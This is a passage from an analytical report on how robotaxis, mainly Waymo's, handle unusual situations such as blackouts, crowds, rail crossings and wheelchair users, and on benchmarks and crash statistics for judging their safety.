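The remedy depends on Waymo knowing what is confusing its cars. An earthquake could confuse them with rubble, fallen wires and closed bridges all at once, and it might cut the mobile network they need to ask for help. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman says that stopping and asking for help fails when too many cars do it at the same time.

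Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking. San Francisco wants the state to require companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and test them in exercises with city agencies. The city has the better argument. Waymo found the fault in its confirmation system because a blackout exposed it, and an exercise might have done so without blocking any streets.

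Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) indicates that Waymo also initially treated the number of stalled cars as confidential. The company released the totals at the end of January, but the city still has no access to the times and places of the individual stops, which it would need to plan around them.

### The Fourth of July, 2026

Six months later, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Waymo's cars blocked intersections as the crowd went home, leaving some people stuck behind them for more than three hours. KQED reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area, and The Frisc describes long lines of Waymos in front of cars, shuttles and buses.

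The crowd would have caused a traffic jam without any robotaxis. Radio Big Boy's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), citing NBC News, also lists unplanned road closures as a cause. No account separates the delay Waymo caused from the rest.

But a car that always gives way is badly suited to a crowd. If people cross in front of it at random, one every two seconds on average, and it needs six clear seconds to get through, it will wait about half a minute on average. If twice as many people cross, the average wait is more than six and a half minutes, because six-second gaps become much rarer. Human drivers deal with this by edging forward until somebody lets them through. Google had already taught its cars to do the same at four-way stops.

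BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that some of the Waymos ran out of charge in the jam and stopped in the middle of the road. Many of the stranded cars were Jaguar I-PACEs, which have a battery of about 90 kilowatt-hours. If the computers, sensors and air conditioning use 3 kilowatts, three hours of standing still takes only a tenth of that, so the cars that died had probably entered the jam with little charge left and could not reach a charger. If so, this was a fleet management failure, and sending cars away to charge before the show ended would have prevented some of it.

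At least two Waymos drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire. Rose Peterson, a passenger in one of the two cars, said the car smelled like it was burning and then stalled at the next intersection. In NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026), a passenger said her car did not appear to slow down before driving over illegal fireworks in the street. Nobody was hurt in that incident.

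Waymo's software may have missed the fireworks, or detected them and classified them as harmless. A firework lying on the road is about the size of a drinks can, and cars drive over litter of that size every day. The sparks should have been easy to see in the camera images, but the software would need to connect them with the small object underneath. The cars should have stopped a few metres short for a minute, but they did not.

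Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary about the blackout and the Fourth of July, arguing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough."

### Past the stop arm in Austin

On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped between the arm of a railway crossing and the tracks, and a train went past in front of it. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* reports Waymo's explanation, which the local station KXAN obtained. Waymo said the lights had only just begun to flash, and the car calculated that braking hard enough to stop before the arm would risk a rear-end collision, so it braked more gently and stopped more than 2.5 metres from the tracks.

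Stopping and continuing can both be dangerous. A car that is already close to where it must stop has to brake unusually hard, and a driver following closely might not react in time. The same problem arises when a school bus's stop arm swings out late.

The alternative was to keep going. US rules require crossing signals to start at least 20 seconds before a train arrives, and a car that close, traveling at 35 mph, would be across in two or three seconds. Continuing is safe only if there is room on the far side, and it means passing a flashing red signal. Human drivers often do this when they are too close to stop.

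Stopping between the arm and the rails was a compromise that left little margin. A train 3 metres wide overhangs each rail by about 0.8 metres. If Waymo measured from the nearest rail, the train passed about 1.7 metres from the car. Waymo determined that the car was in no danger, which seems right as long as the car stayed where it was.

Everything known about the decision comes from Waymo, which has not published the car's speed, its distance from the arm or the position of any vehicle behind it. The company stopped using routes with similar crossings while it did more tests, and said that its cars had handled more than 300 similar crossings without a problem. One bad stop in about 300 is a fairly high rate for a railway if the lights began to flash late in all of those cases, but the number is not much use if most of them involved no train.

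### On the tracks in Phoenix and San Diego

On 7 January 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove onto light-rail tracks near Central and Southern avenues in Phoenix. It stopped as a train approached, the passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). There was no collision or injury.

According to SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks*, the rail operator, Valley Metro, said it cleared up the disruption in under 15 minutes. Trains from the two directions swapped passengers and turned back.

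Waymo has not explained why the car was there. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, suggested that nearby construction had confused it, and pointed out that the tracks were less than a year old. SlashGear says that Waymo "apparently" had old map data. That is possible, but the article gives no evidence, and IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* mentions a report that the cars receive weekly route updates. A week-old map would include the tracks but might not show a lane that a crew had moved the day before. The car could also have had a correct map and misread the markings.

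On 16 November 2026, a Waymo stopped on the tracks at San Diego's County Center/Little Italy trolley station, the crossing gates came down, and the car reversed through one of them. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that the transit agency is looking into why the car did this, and that Waymo did not answer questions about it. According to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a station guard told the local broadcaster CBS8 that two passengers got out when they saw the gates falling and that the empty car then backed away. The impact broke the gate and the car's rear window, but nobody was injured.

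It is unclear why the car stopped on the tracks. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* blames a wrong turn and suggests that tracks set into the street can confuse navigation software, but it attributes the wrong turn to unnamed local reports and gets the date wrong by a day. A queue of traffic ahead is an equally plausible cause. It is also unclear whether the car reversed on its own or at a remote worker's suggestion.

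Reversing was the right decision. Crossing gates are designed to break so that a trapped driver can push through them. Waymo's 2025 recall had been about cars that hit gates, but software that treats every gate as solid would have kept this car on the tracks. The software, or the person helping it, had to recognise that breaking the gate was much better than being hit by a train.

Waymo's advice to passengers has a similar weakness. The company tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened if a car cannot proceed, although they may use their own judgement and leave. Staying put is sensible on most roads, but the passengers in Phoenix and San Diego were right to leave because their cars were on a railway line.

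### The stoppage in Wuhan

Cars can also stop together for reasons other than uncertainty about the road. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across the city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

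Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Gioino (2026) writes in Fortune that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. One passenger needed half an hour to reach customer support, according to a reporter's post that ForkLog relayed. The same post mentions crashes, and a video appears to show one, but the police statements did not include the number of crashes.

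The cause is known only roughly. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communications breakdown was the likely cause. Baidu had not commented publicly when the article appeared.

Perception errors are a very unlikely cause, because they would have had to affect many cars on different roads at the same moment. If the network failed, it is still unclear why the cars stopped in live lanes. Zoox says its vehicles can pull over without a connection to staff, and a car that can still perceive and steer should be able to reach the side of the road. Either the fault also disabled the driving software, or Baidu had designed the cars to stop wherever they were.

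In response, China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The freeze limits how many cars a single fault can stop, but Baidu already had more than 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan.

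## What tests show about recognising unfamiliar people, objects and behaviour

An incident report shows that a failure happened. To find out how often it happens, researchers test a system on many similar scenes and count its mistakes.

In an *open-loop* test, a model uses recorded sensor data to propose a path, but no car follows it. A path that would have hit someone only results in a poor score. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives a simulated or real car, so each decision changes what the sensors detect next. Open-loop tests are easier to build from real recordings, but they can't show whether a car would recover from a bad decision or make it worse.

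### A wheelchair moving backwards

Jutta Treviranus directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada. In *We Count*, a talk she gave during the Covid pandemic, she said that in 2015 she tested machine-learning models that guide self-driving cars through intersections. She used the example of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, "effectively but very erratically". Treviranus said every model would have driven on and run her friend over.

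The developers told her to come back after they had trained their models on more data about wheelchair users at intersections. She did, and the newer models made the same choice with greater confidence. She says this was because the data had taught them that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

A small calculation shows how more data could have this effect. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wheelchair will roll backwards by counting the wheelchairs it has seen and adding one imaginary case in each direction, so that the estimate is never zero. After ten wheelchairs that all rolled forwards, the estimate is one in 12, or about 8 per cent. After 1,000, it is one in 1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. The extra data improves the forecasts for most wheelchair users but worsens the forecast for one who rolls backwards.

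If a wheelchair user backs into the road at 1.8 metres a second, she will be 3.6 metres further out after two seconds. A model that goes by the direction her chair faces would predict that she moves 3.6 metres back towards the pavement. Its forecast would be wrong by 7.2 metres, or about two lane widths. Giving more weight to her measured motion would correct the error, as with the towed pickup that Waymo's robotaxis hit in Phoenix.

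Treviranus's account is plausible but weak as evidence. She does not name the models or their developers, or say how many she tested, so nobody can repeat the test. She also described such a friend differently in an earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017). There he is a man called Adam, who has cerebral palsy, moves faster than most pedestrians and cranes his neck to look behind him. The article appeared two years after the date she later gave for the test, but it does not mention one. She wrote only that machines were unlikely to understand Adam better than strangers do, and announced a planned series of secret tests for developers. She may have had two friends in mind, or changed details to protect someone's privacy.

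In retelling the story, DREDF (2022), an American disability-rights organisation, writes that the system failed to recognise the woman as a person. Treviranus did not claim this in the talk. If the models predicted that she would move forwards because she was in a wheelchair, they had probably identified her correctly but were wrong about her movement. DREDF calls this kind of evidence anecdotal.

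### Counting the people a detector misses

There are few recent public figures on how often driving software detects wheelchair users in traffic. Overall pedestrian scores are a poor substitute. If 20 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test use wheelchairs, a detector that misses only those 20 still finds 99.8 per cent of the pedestrians.

Reporting wheelchair users separately would expose that failure, but 20 people are too few to show that a detector is safe. Even if it found all 20, its true miss rate could be nearly 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 varied cases without a miss.

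Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications*, point out that the labels in existing datasets of mobility aids record only that a wheelchair is present, not its frame or how its user propels it. Software trained on such labels may learn to find wheelchairs without learning that a powered chair and one pushed along by foot move differently.

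Ahmed and colleagues, who want vehicles to accommodate wheelchair users better, collected 467 photographs to test whether models could tell types of wheelchair apart. They trained the models on other images, so the test also measured how well the models worked on pictures from a new source. The convolutional networks, a standard type of image-recognition model, did well on clean images but got worse under strong blur. The test did not measure detection in traffic, but the result is still a warning for road use, because distance, rain and motion also remove detail from an image.

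### Objects that fit no label

Software that must assign every object a type from a fixed list will mislabel anything not on the list. Anomaly benchmarks test whether a model can instead detect that an object is unlike its training data. The model scores how unfamiliar each pixel of a street image looks, and researchers compare those scores with the object's known outline.

Benchmarks supply unfamiliar objects in several ways. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), which researchers still use, has 100 real photographs for its anomaly task and treats every previously unseen object as an anomaly. Part of Fishyscapes, another widely used benchmark, contains synthetic objects. These add variety, but a model may react to the unnatural edges or shadows around them and miss real objects.

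Researchers can also make familiar objects unfamiliar to a model by leaving them out of its training data. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports tests on a dataset that treats trains and motorcycles as unknown. This works only if the objects are strictly excluded from training, because a model could otherwise lose points for correctly recognising something it has learned. According to *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025), one established benchmark counts children and bicycles as anomalies even though both appear in the training data that such models commonly use.

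### False alarms at 95 per cent recall

A common measure in these benchmarks is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall, where recall is the share of the unfamiliar objects' pixels that the model flags.

An unfamiliar object might cover 10,000 pixels of a 2-million-pixel picture. Researchers lower the alarm threshold until the model flags 9,500 of those 10,000 pixels, which is 95 per cent recall. They then count how many of the other 1,990,000 pixels it flags. If it flags 99,500, the false-positive rate is 5 per cent.

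That sounds low, but the ordinary pixels outnumber the object's pixels by almost 200 to one:

| False-positive rate at 95% recall | Ordinary pixels flagged | Share of flagged pixels that belong to the object |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99,500 | 9% |
| 1% | 19,900 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1,990 | 83% |

At 5 per cent, more than nine in ten flagged pixels are false alarms. Scattered false pixels do little harm because software can ignore them, but a patch of them in the car's lane looks like an obstacle.

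A braking system needs a very low false-alarm rate because it processes so many pictures. At ten a second, a car processes 36,000 an hour. If one in 10,000 produced a false obstacle and the car braked each time, it would brake needlessly about every 17 minutes. Software can wait until an alarm persists over several pictures, which filters out brief errors. But a shadow or a patch of fresh tar may look just as strange in every picture, and waiting delays braking when the obstacle is real. In Tempe, Uber's system suppressed emergency braking for a second, a delay Uber had introduced to deal with false alarms.

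A model can also score well while missing an entire object. Suppose 9,600 of the 10,000 unfamiliar pixels belong to a sofa and 400 to a duck. A model can reach 95 per cent recall by flagging most of the sofa and none of the duck. For this reason, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* also scores connected groups of pixels, which roughly correspond to whole objects. The choice of measure affects the ranking. The 2024 method that treated trains and motorcycles as unknown came first on the benchmark for false alarms at 95 per cent recall, but sixth on a measure of how well its marked regions overlapped the real objects.

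*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* argues that the older benchmarks are also too easy, and proposes one with more varied weather, more complicated scenes and a wider range of objects. But even a perfect anomaly detector would not measure how dangerous an object is to hit, which Waymo's software misjudged with the utility pole in Phoenix.

### Selecting rare scenes from millions of miles

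Unusual behaviour is harder to test than unusual objects, because one picture rarely shows what someone is doing. In 2025 Waymo released the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E), which contains 4,021 recorded 20-second driving scenes for testing how models respond to rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the dataset's total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds would come to about 22.

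Waymo selected the scenes with hand-written rules and language models that can interpret images. The rules used labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the recordings. They covered many of the situations in which robotaxis have failed, including flooded roads, animals, rail crossings, people in uniform directing traffic and emergency vehicles blocking the road. For one category, Waymo had Google's Gemini model search the recordings for particular rare objects.

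Xu and colleagues tried the method on 6.4 million miles of recordings. It picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept 30 per cent of those, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the miles driven. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the related competition, gives the figure as less than 0.003 per cent, which is probably a misplaced decimal point. At 0.03 per cent, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would cover about 1,200 such miles in that time.

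Because the search relied on Waymo's own labels, it probably found some kinds of rare scene more easily than others. If the software had labelled a woman in a wheelchair as a cyclist, for example, a rule for finding unusual pedestrians could have missed her. Human reviewers could remove ordinary scenes from the selection but could not add scenes the search had missed.

### How people score a path

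In this open-loop test, the model receives pictures from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and a general instruction to go left, right or straight on. It then proposes where the car should be over the next five seconds.

Waymo built the answer key in several steps:

1. Reviewers found the earliest moment at which the problem was visible in the cameras and the car had to make a decision.
2. Waymo's software generated up to 64 possible paths and narrowed them down, usually to fewer than 12.
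3. Reviewers chose three contrasting paths, at least one of them good.
4. They gave each path ten points and took off two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. They could deduct more when a path had several faults.

A model scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. At 25 mph, it gets the full score of the matching path if it is within 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds, and within 1.8 metres to the side and 7.2 metres ahead or behind after five. The score falls steeply beyond those limits: if the error is *r* times the limit, the score is multiplied by 0.1 to the power of *r* − 1.

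For example, a proposed path might follow one that reviewers gave ten points, but be 1.2 metres to the side of it after three seconds. This is 1.2 times the 1-metre limit, so the path gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3 points, for that moment. If it is back within the limit after five seconds, it gets ten points for that moment. The rater feedback score is the average of the two, 8.2.

Scores run from 4 to 10, so an average of 8 is less impressive than it sounds. A model that turns right when every rated path turns left gets 4, as does one that drives at high speed between two acceptable paths.

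The older measure, distance from the recorded path, is a poor alternative because several different paths may be safe. *WOD-E2E* (2026), a supplement to the dataset's paper, compares distance and the rater feedback score with a simulation in which other road users react to the chosen path. The rater feedback score agreed with the simulation on the best path 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for distance. This supports Waymo's choice of measure, though the score still disagreed with the simulation in almost one case in five. The simulated car also had to follow a fixed path, so the comparison did not test whether a model could correct itself.

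### What a score of 8 leaves out

Waymo's simple baseline model scored 7.53. The best published result as of October 2026 was 8.135, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Scores are lower on the scenes that Waymo found by searching for rare objects. The smaller of two models in *DriveMA* (2026) averaged 8.06 overall but 7.25 on those scenes.

None of these numbers is a crash rate. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the proposed paths more directly, using 151 scenes and three planning models. Human reviewers compared each path with the one the recorded car had taken, and judged whether the proposed path added any of 32 dangers or driving faults based on California's driver handbook. AI tools then checked the reviewers' judgements.

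The researchers' reconstruction of Poutine, a strong 2025 model, added at least one problem in 65 per cent of scenes. RAP, another leading model, did so in 51 per cent. Even among the paths with the highest rater feedback scores, 40 per cent added a problem.

Those percentages include poor driving as well as immediate danger, and Sun and colleagues told reviewers to count every plausible future risk. The collision category is more informative. Reviewers found added collision risks in 17 per cent of the Poutine paths and 9 per cent of the RAP paths. Judging the paths takes skill, since the three project researchers agreed with each other more than the outside reviewers did. The 151 scenes were also filtered, so the percentages do not apply to the whole dataset, let alone to ordinary driving.

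The tolerances help explain how a dangerous path can score well. A path that passes a pedestrian with 80 centimetres to spare may be acceptable, while one that is 90 centimetres closer hits her. Both could fall within the 1-metre limit and get the same score.

A five-second test is also short for some kinds of unusual behaviour. For example, a model could get full marks for slowing down at the start of the 2014 duck chase but still drive off too soon.

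### Models that reason in words

One proposed remedy is a model that describes the situation in words before it chooses a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo first writes a short chain of causes and effects, for example that a cone is blocking the lane, so the car moves left. A second part of the model turns the images and this text into a path. General knowledge about the world might then help the model handle scenes missing from its driving data.

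In *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent*, Jing, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a model that works through four steps, from perceiving the scene to making a plan, and then outputs one of 20 named intentions, such as turning left or pulling over. When they changed the intention but kept the scene the same, the model produced a clearly different path, so the words influenced the driving. The model's test score was 7.74, which was not among the best.

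Published scores on Waymo's test do not show a clear advantage for written reasoning:

| Model | Language before the path | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's baseline | None | 7.53 |
| AutoVLA | Written reasoning | 7.56 |
| Jing and colleagues' model | Written reasoning | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | None | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Written reasoning | 7.99 |
| RAP | None | 8.04 |
| DriveMA, larger version | Named manoeuvre | 8.08 |
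| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted by Seo and Joa | Written reasoning | 8.14 |

The best model in the table reasons in words, but it beats RAP by only 0.1 points. Waymo's baseline gained about as much in an internal test when it sampled several paths instead of one. The models also differ in size, training data and training method, so the table cannot isolate the effect of language.

Seo and Joa came closer to isolating it by changing how strongly the text influenced Alpamayo 1.5. They had the model compute each step of its path with and without the text, and blended the two results. A weight of 0 removes the text's influence, and a weight of 1 gives the original model's result. Their own controller chose a new weight at every step.

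The tests ran in Alpasim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives. In the closed-loop version, Alpamayo drove 300 ten-second scenes, and it passed a scene if the car caused no collision and stayed on the road.

| Influence of the written reasoning | Scenes passed out of 300 | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 254 | 10 |
| Full (the original model) | 252 | 13 |
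| Adjusted at every step | 262 | 7 |

Reasoning seems to have helped a little, but each version drove each scene only once, and a difference of nine or ten passes could be chance. Seo and Joa do not describe the 300 scenes as especially rare, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help with rare events such as ducks or traffic breaks.

In the open-loop test, however, Alpamayo did slightly better without its reasoning text. In that test it only proposed paths, and the researchers measured how far these were from the recorded drive. A developer who relied on that test alone might have removed the reasoning text, which would have led to more collisions in the closed-loop simulation.

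Wrong reasoning can also mislead the car. In one scene, the text called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the original model followed it off the recorded path. Seo and Joa cite earlier research in which fewer than half of a driving model's written explanations matched the scene. Even an accurate explanation sometimes led to a path that went much too far ahead.

Alpamayo was also slow in the simulation, producing a new plan only every 2.5 seconds. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 28 metres in that time, so it would need a second, faster system to react to someone who steps out between plans. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an earlier version, mentions tests on a real vehicle, but a road test can show how well a model handles rare events only if it includes many of them.

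### Generated floods and tornadoes

Developers can also create rare events in simulation. A simulator that replays a reconstructed drive works well only near the route the original car took. NVIDIA says its generative simulator, OmniDreams, can produce the view after a right turn at an intersection where the recorded car went straight. This allows closed-loop tests in which the software makes a very different decision from the original driver.

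In February 2026 Waymo announced a similar system, the Waymo World Model, which is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates matching camera and lidar data. Examples include a tornado, a raging fire, a reckless driver leaving the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture (Waymo, 2026). A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the company could now explore situations its fleet had never directly observed.

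The examples show that Waymo can generate such scenes, but not how well its cars drive in them or whether training in simulation improves their driving on the road. Two months after the announcement, a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove into it. Nobody outside the company knows whether Waymo had trained its software on simulated floods by then, but being able to generate them did not prevent the mistake.

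The simulation also has to reproduce the details the car relies on. Real floodwater, for example, leaves gaps in the lidar data. If a simulator produces a solid surface instead, the car may learn to stop for a signal that real water does not give. A simulator that has learned mostly from people in wheelchairs rolling forwards may also be bad at generating someone rolling backwards, and a developer first has to think of asking for it.

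Another weakness of closed-loop simulation, Sun and colleagues point out, is that simulated drivers may give way too readily. A car that speeds up when it should yield can then pass the test because they get out of its way.

### Why robotaxis may do better or worse

Public results are a poor guide to how a commercial robotaxi would perform on the same scenes. Waymo's dataset provides camera images but no lidar or radar data, and some models use only part of it. For example, *GGDriver* (2026) uses four of the eight cameras. Waymo's baseline uses only the current images, so it cannot measure from earlier ones how a pedestrian has been moving. A Waymo robotaxi has more sensors, a detailed map, a record of recent movement and a separate check on its planned path, so it should avoid some of the mistakes that the public models make.

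A self-driving car can also fail in ways that these tests do not cover, as Waymo's cars did around school buses and in the San Francisco blackout. A test that scores one path over five seconds does not include remote staff, a queue of other robotaxis or conflicts between the company's own rules.

Waymo's *Challenges* says the company is not running formal competitions in 2026, but its public leaderboards remain open. Waymo could use them to show how its commercial system compares with other entries on the hidden scenes, provided it had not trained the system on those recordings. A more useful figure for wheelchair users would be how often Waymo's cars fail to detect them in time to stop, with separate results for night, rain and wheelchair users who move backwards.

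## Whether unusual incidents are representative of risk

Most public evidence about self-driving cars in unusual situations comes from a few dozen incidents, while Waymo's robotaxis drive about four million miles a week. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. On this view, people remember incidents because they are odd, but safety should be measured by how often the cars hurt someone.

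The opposing argument is that, because all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, an unusual incident can expose a shared fault before anyone is injured. A crash rate will reflect that fault only after people have been hit.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

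| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist involved | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64 to 92% |

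The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts, so the ranges here come from a standard calculation for counts of rare events. This calculation treats the human rate as exact, which makes the ranges somewhat too narrow.

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police-reported crashes on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

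The count of three serious crashes is uncertain because Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police report does, and marks its severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Waymo's figures to the end of 2025 also imply three serious crashes, so the count did not rise over another 100 million miles. The cars may have improved, or some police reports may still be missing.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, one in 2024 covering 7.1 million miles and one in 2025 covering 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the first paper found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. ("ADS" stands for automated driving system.) The 271-million-mile figures use the same method but come from the company's own update.

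Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million miles of driving, as summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

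In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between 1,024 expected crashes and 183 actual ones, so its accuracy depends on how well Waymo estimated the crash rate for human drivers.

### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger checked the comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They have submitted the study to a journal, but it was still a preprint in July 2026.

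Companies must report even very minor contacts involving self-driving cars, while human drivers often report nothing. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that time. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent range of 60 to 75 per cent. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on little driving.

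The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less overall than human drivers, but it can't confirm the company's claims about pedestrians and cyclists. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists could be anywhere from about 60 per cent below the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

The researchers also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. Jang's results suggest that a company's wording can influence the reader. He used an AI model to identify, from the descriptions alone, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Human readers may be less easily influenced, and two of the three IIHS researchers had to agree on each case.

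A robotaxi also has no driver to injure and often no passengers. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. This lowers the injury rate even if the cars crash just as hard. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries, and its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer, but it supports the overall record better than the exact percentage for injuries.

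Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that average human driving is much too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues similarly note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

### How much the benchmark matters

Waymo's and IIHS's estimates of how often human drivers have injury crashes are close in two cities and differ widely in two others. The middle column below shows the IIHS figure after Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

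| City | IIHS human rate (per million miles) | After correction | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times the corrected IIHS rate. Most of the gap is probably geographic, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the places where its cars drive most. Dense city streets have more crashes per mile, so the adjustment is reasonable in principle.

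The choice of benchmark has a large effect on the result. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 90 per cent below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers but only 64 per cent below the corrected IIHS rate. The data cover different years, so neither percentage is exact. Waymo does much better than human drivers on both benchmarks, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco is uncertain.

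### What caused the serious crashes

If unusual situations were the main danger, they should turn up often among the crashes that hurt people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on Waymo's reports to NHTSA on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026.

- In 48 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of them.
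- In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction.
- In another 12, someone crashed into a moving Waymo, for example by turning left across its path.

That leaves six of the 78. The great majority of the 78 were ordinary crashes, and most resulted from other people's mistakes. The article concludes that when a Waymo did contribute to a crash, it was almost always because the car had been too cautious. Waymo wrote the reports, but a company would find it hard to misdescribe a crash in which its car was hit from behind at a red light.

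In 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183), one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with 17 per cent for human drivers. Waymo's rate of such crashes is about half the human rate, but the reduction is much larger for other types. For example, Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate.

This is strong evidence for Adkins's view. Ducks, towed pickups and burning fireworks account for few, if any, of the crashes that have injured people.

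### The child in Santa Monica

An ordinary hazard led to one of Waymo's most widely discussed crashes. In January 2026, a robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a double-parked SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph.

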